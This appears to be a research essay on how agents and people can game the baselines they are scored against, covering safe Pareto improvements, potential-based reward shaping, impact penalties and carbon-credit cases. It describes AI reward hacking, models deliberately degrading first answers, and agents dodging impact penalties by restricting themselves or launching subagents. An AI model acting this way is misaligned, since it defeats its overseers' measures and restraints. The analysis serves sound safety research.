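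Another fix is to let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements on a world without the AI, which rules out torturing anyone who objects. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, the researcher davidad similarly wants plans for AI to come "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", and proposes finding them by Nash bargaining from the random-dictator baseline.

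Cederborg replies that for a large population, no powerful AI would be a Pareto improvement. For example, one person might believe that heretics must be punished, and prefer a world with no AI to one ruled by an AI that spares them, while another is a heretic who does not want to be punished. Whatever the AI does, one of them is worse off than if nobody had built it.

The argument assumes that no amount of wealth could compensate the believer. If sparing the heretics is as bad for the believer as losing 5 units of wealth, an AI that also gives the believer 6 units makes both people better off. Most people already live and trade with others whose conduct they condemn, so most could probably be compensated. But a strict Pareto rule would block the AI if even one believer, among eight billion people, could not be. Davidad's "as close as possible" avoids this problem but, like Drexler's "almost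 everyone", does not specify whose objections to override.

In a comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests that the AI consider a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of it. Like Nozick's baseline, this removes the power to harm from the no-deal outcome. It also depends on a moral judgment, because a fanatic who believed that punishment saves souls would describe the wish to punish Steve as concern for him.

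Powerful parties may reject any such rule. Another commenter on the same post points out that states with strong militaries will compare a deal with what they could get by acting without one.

### Improving on a default that nobody can predict

Even if the parties agree that the baseline is what would happen without a deal, they may disagree about what that would be. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If each driver expects the other to swerve, no compromise looks like an improvement to both. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this even if they don't.

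A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as the default, however the default would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a trusted representative, who can either send the army to demand the desert or hold back. The countries agree beforehand that neither will raise an army, and they instruct their representatives to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war.

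| | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will make the same choices. Only the result of a clash changes. If each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out one time in 16 by default. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75 by default and 1 under the agreement. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that the agreement can't leave either of them worse off than the default.

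This guarantee rules out some good deals. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the default might give the two parties either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4 with equal probability, an average of 2 each. A certain 3 each would be better for both on average, but it isn't safe, because whoever would have received 4 loses 1. The parties may also disagree about which of several safe improvements to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever one the others demand, since it will often gain from any of them.

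### When the default responds to the agreement

The guarantee compares outcomes for a given pair of representatives. Suppose Aliceland knows that a clash is now harmless and so appoints someone who always demands the desert, while Bobbesia's representative still demands it a quarter of the time.

| | Aliceland expects | Bobbesia expects |
|---|---|---|
| Original representatives, no agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
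| Original representatives, agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Aliceland always demands, no agreement | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Aliceland always demands, agreement | 1.75 | 0.25 |

With Aliceland's new representative in place, the agreement still raises Bobbesia's payoff from −0.75 to 0.25. But Bobbesia would have had 0.75 if nobody had thought of such agreements. The agreement is a safe improvement relative to the default, which the prospect of the agreement has made worse.

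The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, compares this to moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks. It considers two conditions that a party might require before joining. Under "participation independence", the other side's demands must be the same as if the party had refused to join. Under "foreknowledge independence", they must be the same as if the other side had known in advance that the party would refuse. If Aliceland appoints its aggressive representative because it expects Bobbesia to join, and would keep that representative even if Bobbesia refused, it meets the first condition but violates the second.

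Foreknowledge independence protects Bobbesia better, but it seems harder to verify. Bobbesia can read the representative's instructions, but not the instructions Aliceland would have written without the agreement. Aliceland may not have planned the change, because if clashes no longer do any harm, hard bargainers will tend to get better results and more appointments.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study computer programs that bargain for their owners and can read each other's code. The programs keep their original demands, but when those demands would lead to a bad outcome, they "renegotiate" to a better one that both accept. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper proves that each party prefers to join the renegotiation, assuming that the parties commit independently, can verify how each other's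 programs would have responded to different programs, and don't expect those who refuse to join to bargain harder against those who do. The Center does not yet know how far the result depends on these assumptions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a method that also weakens the motive for demanding more. In their version of Chicken, the second driver can concede outright, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never do this by default, but 8 is the largest total available, so the drivers agree to the concession and share the gains through payments. Each then writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement specifies which actions and payments follow from their choices.

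| | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is still worthwhile exactly when the chance that the other driver dares is below one in six. Unlike the countries' representatives, the drivers don't have to pretend that a harmless outcome is terrible, because the payoffs in the table are real. But the agreement has to preserve some of the danger to keep the incentives unchanged, so when both drivers write "dare", a lottery still makes them crash five times in twelve.

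## How can an agent gain by moving its own baseline?

Baseline manipulation means getting a better score by changing the baseline without improving the outcome. The lake agent did this by falsifying the measurements behind its forecast. An agent can also do it without deceiving anybody, most simply by making a mess and then cleaning it up.

### Rewards for each improvement

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each one-point rise in a room's cleanliness score and loses nothing when the score falls. The score starts at 10. If the robot lets it fall to 4 and then restores it to 10, the robot earns 6 points, and it can repeat this indefinitely. After five rounds it has 30 points, but the room is no cleaner than at the start. A robot that kept the score at 10 would have earned nothing.

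Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, produced this behavior by accident. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

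Designers add such rewards, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent may take very long to find a distant goal by trial and error. Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduces the bicycle problem to a few positions in a row. Every step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. With 3 extra points for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back then earns 1 point each time, so the agent does better by repeating it forever than by finishing. If a step back also loses 3 extra points, going forward and back loses 2 points, as it would without shaping.

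Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how good the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, the extra reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

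Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as in any telescoping sum. With γ = 1, a run that ends where it began earns nothing extra, however many detours it includes. The cleaning robot would lose 6 points while the room got dirty and then earn them back.

If the designers also set the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence that. The value of every action in a state then falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Ng and colleagues proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this unless the designers know more about the environment. They also traced several known failures of reward shaping to rewards of other forms.

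The potential Φ does not have to be accurate, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if designers keep revising Φ during training. But *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) specifies that the extra reward must use the same discount factor as the agent's total reward, and that the potential at the end must be zero.

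If the final potential is set to zero, the agent loses at the end whatever reward it received for progress. This shaping guides the agent towards some other goal, but gives it no reason to pursue improvement for its own sake. To reward improvement itself, the designers have to keep the final potential. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards then sum to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), the improvement on the starting state.

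*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) does this deliberately. It trains language models on long computer tasks, such as repairing a retailer's damaged database. A progress score between 0 and 1 rises as the model completes parts of the work and falls if it destroys them. The model earns 1 point for passing the final test, plus a quarter of its final progress score. It learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and without partial credit the model learns nothing from them. Setting the final potential to zero would give those failures equal rewards again.

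In exchange, Hu and colleagues accept a different objective. A successful attempt scores 1.25 points and a failed one at most 0.25. But a strategy that succeeds one time in ten and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125, less than the 0.225 averaged by one that always does nine tenths of the work and never finishes.

### Failing on purpose

Telescoping cancels the states in the middle of a run but not the first one, so an agent that can choose its own starting point can still gain by making it worse.

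This problem arises when developers train language models to correct their own answers. Suppose the first attempt scores r₁ and the second r₂, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second attempt, which encourages corrections and heavily penalizes replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models this way with α = 10. The rewards for the two attempts then add up to

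r₁ + r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁) = 11r₂ − 9r₁.

Two right answers earn 2 points, but a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, so a model that knows the answer scores higher by getting it wrong first.

Giving the same bonus for the first attempt, measured from no answer, would solve this. The two bonuses would add up to 10r₁ + 10(r₂ − r₁) = 10r₂, so the first answer would cancel out. However, the model would then have no particular reason to learn to correct itself. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) tests both extremes using the reward (r₂ − r₁) + wr₁, where w is a weight. When w was 0, training often increased the difference by lowering the first score. When w was 1, only the second answer counted, and the model did not learn to correct its mistakes. The researchers chose w = 0.5, which weakens the incentive to fail first but does not remove it, since two right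 answers get a reward of 0.5 and a wrong answer followed by a right one gets 1.

An agent with an incentive to lower its baseline won't necessarily do so. In Abbasloo and Cheng's runs with the bonus of 10, the share of correct first answers rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for one model and from 27.0% to 32.9% for another, though the second model reached about 37% under the other training methods they tried. An early stage of the training also kept first answers close to the original model's, which may have limited the incentive's effect.

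Abbasloo and Cheng nevertheless report that, in their own code, they have seen models degrade their first answers. In their proposed method, a model answers, argues against its answer, rules on the objection and answers again. It earns 1 point for a correct first answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. A correct final answer earns 1 point, or 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4 points, and one that starts with a wrong answer can earn no more than that, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose. With this method, first answers were correct 55.6% and 36.9% of the time.

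### Giving up options that raise the penalty

When the baseline is a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, an agent can gain by changing what it would have been able to do. Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent under attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, may accept a loss to get rid of options it would never have used.

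In Armstrong's example, a robot in a gridworld earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on a single auxiliary goal, a red button that the robot has no interest in pressing. The distances are Armstrong's, but the other values here are illustrative: 100 points for the blue button, 20 for the red one, and a discount factor γ of 0.8. A robot n steps from the red button could collect 20γⁿ points by going to it, so moving from n steps away to m steps away brings a penalty of 20|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

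The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and leads up to 30 steps away from the red button. The robot can also make itself unable to move south for the next 31 turns. The last 3 steps to the red button all lead south, so the robot would then need at least 34 turns to reach it.

| Plan | Reward for the blue button | Total penalty | Result |
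|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 16.8 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| Detour | 0.0 | 8.3 | −8.3 |
| Block south, then short route | 16.8 | 4.2 | 12.6 |

On the short route, the robot receives a penalty of 20(γ³ − γ⁷) for approaching the red button and the same penalty for moving away from it. If it blocks itself first, it receives a single penalty of 20(γ⁷ − γ³⁴). After that, it can walk past the red button without further penalty, because it would have to wait for the block to end wherever it stands on the route.

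The robot would give up as much as 7.9 points for the block, although it takes the same route to the same button either way and was never going to go south. How much it gains depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses 4.4 points by blocking and only 1.5 by walking past the red button, so blocking south for 31 turns would leave it worse off.

The starting-state and inaction baselines create a similar incentive. Both compare the real robot with one that stays 7 steps from the red button, so the real robot is penalized whenever it gets closer. It can avoid this penalty with any minor handicap that stops it from reaching the button in under 7 turns.

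Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) argues that resetting the baseline at every step does not cause the problem. A penalty for broken vases depends only on the actual state and the baseline state. Under the starting-state or inaction baseline, the agent's actions do not affect the baseline state, so the penalty is an ordinary reward for being in some states and not in others. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty also depends on the previous state, as rewards commonly do. The agent does not gain by restricting its own later choices under any of these baselines. The AUP penalty also depends on the set of actions available to the agent, because it measures what the agent could achieve by acting as well as possible. Removing an action can therefore lower the penalty even if nothing else in the world changes.

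Designers could describe the restriction as part of the state. The list of actions would then stay the same, but there would be an additional state in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. Formally, this agent has consistent preferences and doesn't prefer to restrict itself, but it still enters the state in which it can't go south, to gain the same 7.9 points.

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested having an outside program calculate the penalty as if the agent still had all its options. This blocks the move as long as the agent cannot influence the program. If the agent could convince the program that it would never take certain actions, the program might leave them out of the calculation, and the agent would avoid the penalty just by promising not to take them. The suggestion is also awkward when the agent really has lost options. If a robot has broken its own legs,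 the program would have to calculate the penalty as if the robot could still use them.

### Letting another agent do the work

An agent can also avoid a penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, to do its work. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that after starting the subagent, the agent can do nothing forever. The actual state then matches the stepwise baseline at every step, because both include whatever the subagent is doing. The subagent can pursue the original goal with almost no restrictions.

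The agent may still be penalized for building the subagent, but it can keep this penalty small. In one of Armstrong's gridworlds, the agent programs the subagent to wait two turns before moving, and during those turns the subagent can neither help nor hinder it. The agent could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so AUP without rollouts imposes no penalty for switching the subagent on.

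In the discussion of the post, Krakovna replied that this is the familiar problem of delayed effects, which inaction rollouts are meant to solve. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the subagent's later actions when it creates the subagent. The auxiliary rewards have to register those actions, for example by counting a press of the red button by anyone. Designers could also include an auxiliary reward for every state except the one before the subagent existed, which a subagent could hardly avoid triggering.

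Armstrong answered that a penalty for using a subagent is not enough unless it is larger than the penalty for doing the task honestly. Designers have to set the penalty weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, and at that weight using a carefully designed subagent may bring the smallest penalty. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters and added a reason why the penalty for using a subagent might be smaller. On a winding road, rollouts penalize an agent repeatedly for steering, but only once for handing the driving to a subagent.

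Rollouts that assume a policy other than inaction have a further loophole. The agent can program the subagent to behave well as long as the agent follows that policy, and to act without restriction otherwise. The subagent is then harmless in the rollouts, where the agent follows the policy, but unrestricted in reality, where the agent does nothing. Assuming inaction in the rollouts closes the loophole, because the agent then behaves the same way in the rollouts as in reality.

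Armstrong concludes that rollouts effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. That baseline restrains the subagent, but less than it would restrain the agent. In another of his gridworlds, the agent receives a penalty for being fewer than 8 steps from the red button. The agent's only permitted route to the blue button takes 28 turns, while a subagent can go straight there in 9. Even when the subagent is next to the red button, the agent is still 8 steps away, so it receives no penalty. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

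This works only if the agent cannot give the subagent orders. If it could shout "go south", the subagent's position would count toward the agent's own ability to reach the red button. A penalty on power can therefore reward the agent for creating a machine it does not control.

Designers could add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but they would need to define a subagent. Armstrong compares a subagent that can only go straight with a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither could have turned south, so it makes little sense to ask what either could have achieved.

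Measures that count only losses of ability do better under the inaction baseline. If the agent had to give its legs to the subagent, it could no longer reach the red button and would receive a penalty, unless the subagent obeyed its orders. Measures that do not refer to the agent, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of physical and economic quantities, are unaffected by the switch from agent to subagent. An action changes the air pressure in Dhaka by the same amount whichever of them takes it.

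Armstrong worked out these cases by hand, so they show what the penalties reward but not how easily an agent would learn to exploit them. The cases also require an agent that can build or start another agent. The robots in the gridworld tests of impact penalties could only walk and push things, but software that can launch other programs can already do this.

### Making inaction dangerous

An agent can arrange for bad things, rather than good ones, to happen if it does nothing. If doing nothing would be a disaster, almost anything the agent does next counts as an improvement. The same idea makes threats useful in bargaining.

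Suppose a lake has a quality of 100 and would stay that way. In year 0, an agent installs a gate that will let in waste water unless somebody attends to it every year. The first year of neglect would permanently lower the lake's quality to 70. The agent then attends to the gate every year, and the quality stays at 100.

With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the agent scores 0 for fitting the gate and 100 − 70 = 30 in every later year. Rollouts penalize the agent for the danger when it fits the gate. With γ = 0.9, the rollout after fitting the gate has a value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70 = 73, compared with 100 if the agent had left the lake alone, so the agent scores −27. In each later year, the rollout after attending to the gate again has a value of 73, compared with 70 after neglect, so the agent scores 3.

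| Scoring rule | Fitting the gate | Each later year | Discounted total, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | +30 | +270 |
| Stepwise, rollouts, gains only | 0 | +3 | +27 |
| Stepwise, rollouts, gains and losses | −27 | +3 | 0 |
| Inaction from the beginning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the third row is no accident. Let W(s) be the rollout value of doing nothing from state s onwards, and let V be the lake's quality in the current year. The stepwise score with rollouts is

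(1 − γ)V + γW(s′) − W(s).

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with W as the potential, so they telescope. The total is then the value of the whole course of events minus W(s₀), the value of never having acted. A stepwise baseline therefore gives the same total as the inaction baseline if it includes complete rollouts, counts losses as well as gains, and discounts later scores.

If an overseer adds up the yearly scores without discounting them, the agent's total after ten years is −27 + 30 = 3, and it rises by 3 every year after that. An overseer who doesn't know what the lake was like before the gate sees only the gains.

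A penalty that counts only losses has a different weakness. The agent receives a penalty of 27 when it fits the gate, and from then on its baseline is a ruined lake. Suppose it attends to the gate but spills something that lowers the lake's value to 80. The rollout value is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 70 = 71, which is still above the 70 for neglect, so the agent isn't penalized for the spill. In the example of the car on the winding road, a crash in the baseline hides the spilled coffee in the same way, but here the agent created the bad baseline itself.

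The same thing can happen with any agent whose employers measure its value by what they would lose if they switched it off today. An office assistant that files everything by a system nobody else understands scores higher on this test every month, even if the office worked just as well before it arrived. The assistant doesn't need to plan this, because trial and error can lead to it if developers keep reinforcing whatever raises the score.

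### Putting the baseline out of the agent's reach

A baseline rules out all of these moves if it is completely independent of what the agent does. The starting point must be fixed before the agent's first action, or the agent can lower it by failing on purpose. The forecast of what would have happened must exclude the agent's earlier actions, a condition that the inaction baseline meets but the stepwise baseline may not. The score must also measure something other than the agent's own abilities, or the agent can lower its penalty by restricting itself.

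A baseline is easiest to keep independent of the agent when it can be run separately. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve the algorithms used to train AI models. For each training task, the researchers run the original code with the same hardware, evaluator and twelve-hour budget as the agent's version. The agent cannot affect that run, and any difference in the result comes from the changes it made to the code. The separate baseline requires a second run of up to twelve hours for each task.

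*AutoTuneBench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up the software that serves language models, shows how much a slow baseline can inflate the measured speedup. The researchers' best version of one routine was 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting file, but only 2.03 times as fast as an honest baseline. An agent that wrote its own starting file could get the larger figure by writing a slow one. The researchers also have to measure even an honest baseline again on each machine, because the same settings made a task 1.174 times as fast on one machine and 1.005 times as fast on another of the same model.

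An independent measure of progress can take even more effort to build. Hu and colleagues can score unfinished work because a program first generates a complete, correct version of each task's data and then damages it. Few tasks outside a benchmark come with a known correct version. Hu and colleagues also admit a task only if 14 attempts to game the progress score all earn 0, and they keep the code that measures progress separate from the code that checks the final result.

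The managers of a real lake cannot observe what would have happened without the agent, so they have to forecast it. They could fix the forecast before the agent starts, but when they judge the agent ten years later, an unforeseen drought would count as its failure. They could instead update the forecast with rainfall from a station the agent has no access to, which works because the agent does not cause rain. Before updating it with the number of farms around the lake or the price of fish, they would have to find out whether the agent had influenced those figures. The inaction baseline also brings back the problem of offsetting.

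Excluding the agent's abilities from the measure has its own drawback. AUP can restrain an agent that is gaining power before it uses that power. A measure of outcomes registers the power only when the agent uses it, or when somebody can predict that it will. An agent that acquired the means to drain the lake but left the water alone would get a perfect score.

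## What happened where people could influence the baseline they were measured against?

Artificial agents have moved their own baselines mostly in simulations and worked examples. People have done so for decades in schemes that pay for improvement, and regulators and researchers have data on the results. Some participants raised their baseline while it was being measured, and others exaggerated a baseline they had to predict. Workers and managers have also held back good work because this year's result would become next year's baseline.

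### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries earned credits for burning HFC-23. Polluters in richer countries could buy the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. One credit stood for one metric ton of carbon dioxide, and destroying a ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

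The baseline was the gas a plant would have released without an incinerator, so a plant could raise its baseline by producing more gas. A plant making 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year with a waste rate of 1.4%, which experts considered best practice, would burn 140 tons of HFC-23 and earn about 1.6 million credits. With a waste rate of 3%, it would earn about 3.5 million. According to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

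The regulators had foreseen this and set two caps. A plant could earn credits only up to its highest annual production of refrigerant between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate used to calculate the credits could not exceed 3% or the plant's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower. Plants gained nothing by exceeding the caps, but they still lost credits if they stayed below them.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) analyzes reports from 17 plants that had received credits. Eleven kept their waste rate at or just above the cap, although most plants' rates had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants used up a year's allowance early and could earn no credits for some months. During those months, both produced much less waste per ton of refrigerant. One averaged 1.1% over five months, while its lowest annual rate before the scheme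 had been 1.64%. If 1.1% is what that plant would have achieved without credits, a third of the credits it earned at the 1.64% cap did not represent real reductions.

Two plants are a small sample, and the CDM Methodologies Panel notes that waste rates also depend on how hard a plant is running and on the age of its catalyst. But the plant with the 1.1% rate was producing a typical amount of refrigerant at the time. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

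Production also varied with the crediting rules. The panel counted twelve plants that stopped making refrigerant when they reached the cap. Carbon Market Watch describes one that made 15 to 20 tons a day until it reached its cap, shut down in April 2008 and started again on May 1, the first day of its new crediting year.

A related scheme called Joint Implementation left most of the oversight to the host country. Two projects in Russia had used the CDM's caps until June 2011, when they dropped them and recalculated their credits back to January 2010. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that waste rose abruptly in that same quarter, to levels the plants had never reached. A third project never had caps, and its waste also increased when it began to earn credits. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates, not higher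 production. At one plant, waste of another greenhouse gas, SF6, rose from 2% to 16.9% of useful output, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79% of those issued while no caps applied. This is stronger evidence than the CDM data, because all four plants changed their behavior just when the reward changed. The damage came from buyers who used the credits to justify their own emissions, not from the extra gas, which the plants burned.

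Not everyone agrees that the CDM's HFC-23 projects did harm overall. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied 12 of them and concluded that the excess credits were nearly balanced by real reductions that earned no credits. They argue that demand for refrigerant was growing, so without the scheme the plants would eventually have released more gas than the fixed caps allowed for. However, two of their three forecasts apply the growth expected across all developing countries, which includes new factories, to plants that already existed.

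They also point out that the HFC-23 program was announced in 2003 but the baseline years ran until the end of 2004, so managers had time to raise their emissions before the baseline was set. One inflated year could raise the cap on production, which was based on the highest year, but not the cap on the waste rate, which was based on the lowest.

### Buying more electricity before selling the reduction

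Grid operators sometimes pay large customers to use less electricity when supplies are short. They can't observe what a customer would have used otherwise, so they estimate it from recent meter readings. One program in New England calculated the baseline first from a customer's purchases over several working days, then from a rolling average. The average excluded days when the operator accepted the customer's offer to cut demand.

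Suppose a paper mill needs 20 megawatts, generates 15 itself and buys 5. During the initial period it turns its generator down and buys 15. It then goes back to buying 5 and offers a reduction every day at the lowest permitted price. The operator accepts each offer, so the baseline stays at 15, and the mill is paid for a reduction of 10 megawatts while operating as it did before it joined.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission accused two paper mills in Maine of doing this in 2007. In 2013, Rumford Paper Company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million, without admitting or denying a violation. The commission also ordered Lincoln Paper and Tissue to pay $5 million and return about $379,000, and imposed penalties on a consulting firm, Competitive Energy Services, and its managing partner, Richard Silkman. Lincoln and the consultants disputed the charges. The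 repayments indicate roughly how much money was involved at particular sites, but enforcement cases are not a random sample, so they do not show how common the practice was.

### Forests that were supposed to disappear

Forest carbon projects earn credits for deforestation they prevent. The developer predicts how much forest would be lost without the project, usually based on past losses in a nearby reference region. An outside auditor checks the prediction, and a certifier, most often the nonprofit Verra, issues credits for the difference between the predicted and the actual loss. The developer therefore earns more credits by predicting more loss, and the prediction typically stays in force for ten years.

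In 2020, the environmental scientist Thales West and colleagues compared 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon with similar land that had no project. Brazil had cut deforestation sharply after 2004 through government policy, but the developers' baselines relied on the high losses of earlier years. If a region used to lose 1,000 hectares a year and now loses 300 because of better policing, a project that also loses 300 can claim to have saved 700.

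West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, extended the comparison to six other countries. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas chosen to match the project's forest and its past deforestation. Later forest loss in those areas served as the baseline. Only 6 of 26 sites lost significantly less forest than their controls. In Peru, where the results were best, the average saving was 686 hectares a year by one estimate, while the developers had assumed an average loss of 3,661 in their baselines.

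The 18 projects with enough public data would have generated 89 million credits by 2020, according to the developers' predictions. When the synthetic controls are used as the baseline, 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, represented real reductions. Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024) reports that the version published in *Science* gives 6.1%.

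The industry objected strongly. In its technical review, Verra argues that the controls ignored forest type, farming practices and access to markets, and that many of them probably faced little threat of deforestation. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, describe a project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that was in dense rainforest, inside a logging concession it aimed to keep inactive. Three of its four control areas were in savanna, and none had a concession. They also found that removing one filter from the matching procedure reversed the result for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

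Errors in the satellite data can hide a project's success as well. If satellites detect a share d of real deforestation and wrongly report a share f of intact forest as lost, then

measured saving = true saving × (d − f).

For wet tropical forest, Mitchard and colleagues use d = 0.83 and f = 0.002, so the data understate the saving by 17%. For the drier parts of Africa, they use d = 0.19 and f = 0.08, so a project that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped 11% of it.

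They also corrected two calculations. West and colleagues had divided by the number of credits developers predicted instead of the smaller number issued, and had used the wrong figures to convert hectares into carbon. The corrections raise the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Allowing for the satellite error in wet forest as well would bring it to about 12%, which still leaves most of the credits unsupported. The objections to the controls are more serious, because rescaling the result cannot correct for a badly chosen comparison.

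Later studies tested those objections. The University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* describes a 2026 study in which researchers calculated how strongly an unmeasured local factor would have to influence both deforestation and the location of projects to account for the gap. They compared this with the influence of ease of access, one of the strongest known causes of deforestation, and found that for many projects the missing factor would have to be implausibly strong.

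*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined independent evaluations of 44 projects. Most had reduced deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations supported, so about 9% of the claimed saving was real. The gap came from the modeling and the developers' choice of comparison areas, not from the choice of forest data. A 2025 study of 52 projects in 14 countries, as described by the German biodiversity research center iDiv, estimated that avoided deforestation backed 13.2% of tradable credits.

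These studies found a problem of fairly similar size, but they cannot establish the developers' motives. West and colleagues offer three explanations that may all be true: developers projected alarming trends forward in good faith, ten-year baselines went out of date, and some developers inflated their baselines to sell more credits. A developer who honestly picks the more threatened of two possible reference regions produces the same numbers as one who does it for the money. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* adds that nine projects with many credits accounted for much of the excess, so the average is a poor guide to a typical project.

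### Holding back to keep next year's target low

The sociologist Donald Roy worked in 1944 and 1945 in an American machine shop that paid by the piece. Other workers warned him not to earn more than a certain amount an hour, or management would cut the rate for the job. Economists call this the ratchet effect. These workers kept a moving baseline low by doing less than they could, whereas the mills and the refrigerant plants inflated their baselines.

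Martin Weitzman modeled the effect in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), with Soviet factories as the standard example. In a simple version, a factory produces yₜ in year t and receives a bonus of p for each unit above its target bₜ. The planner then moves the target part of the way towards the result:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + λ(yₜ − bₜ)

where λ is between 0 and 1. An extra unit this year earns p at once, but it raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. With an interest rate of r, subtracting all those lost bonuses leaves the extra unit worth

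p · r / (r + λ).

Suppose p is 10, r is 10%, and producing y units takes y²/2 in effort from the manager, so the best output equals the value of an extra unit.

| How the target moves | Value of an extra unit | Output each year |
|---|---|---|
| Never (λ = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| 40% of the way to the last result | 2 | 2 |
| All the way to the last result | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A patient manager does worse for the planner than an impatient one, because future targets matter more when r is lower. The planner could restore full effort in the second row by raising the bonus to 50. That works only if the manager trusts the planner to keep the same formula after seeing the higher output, and Roy's colleagues clearly didn't.

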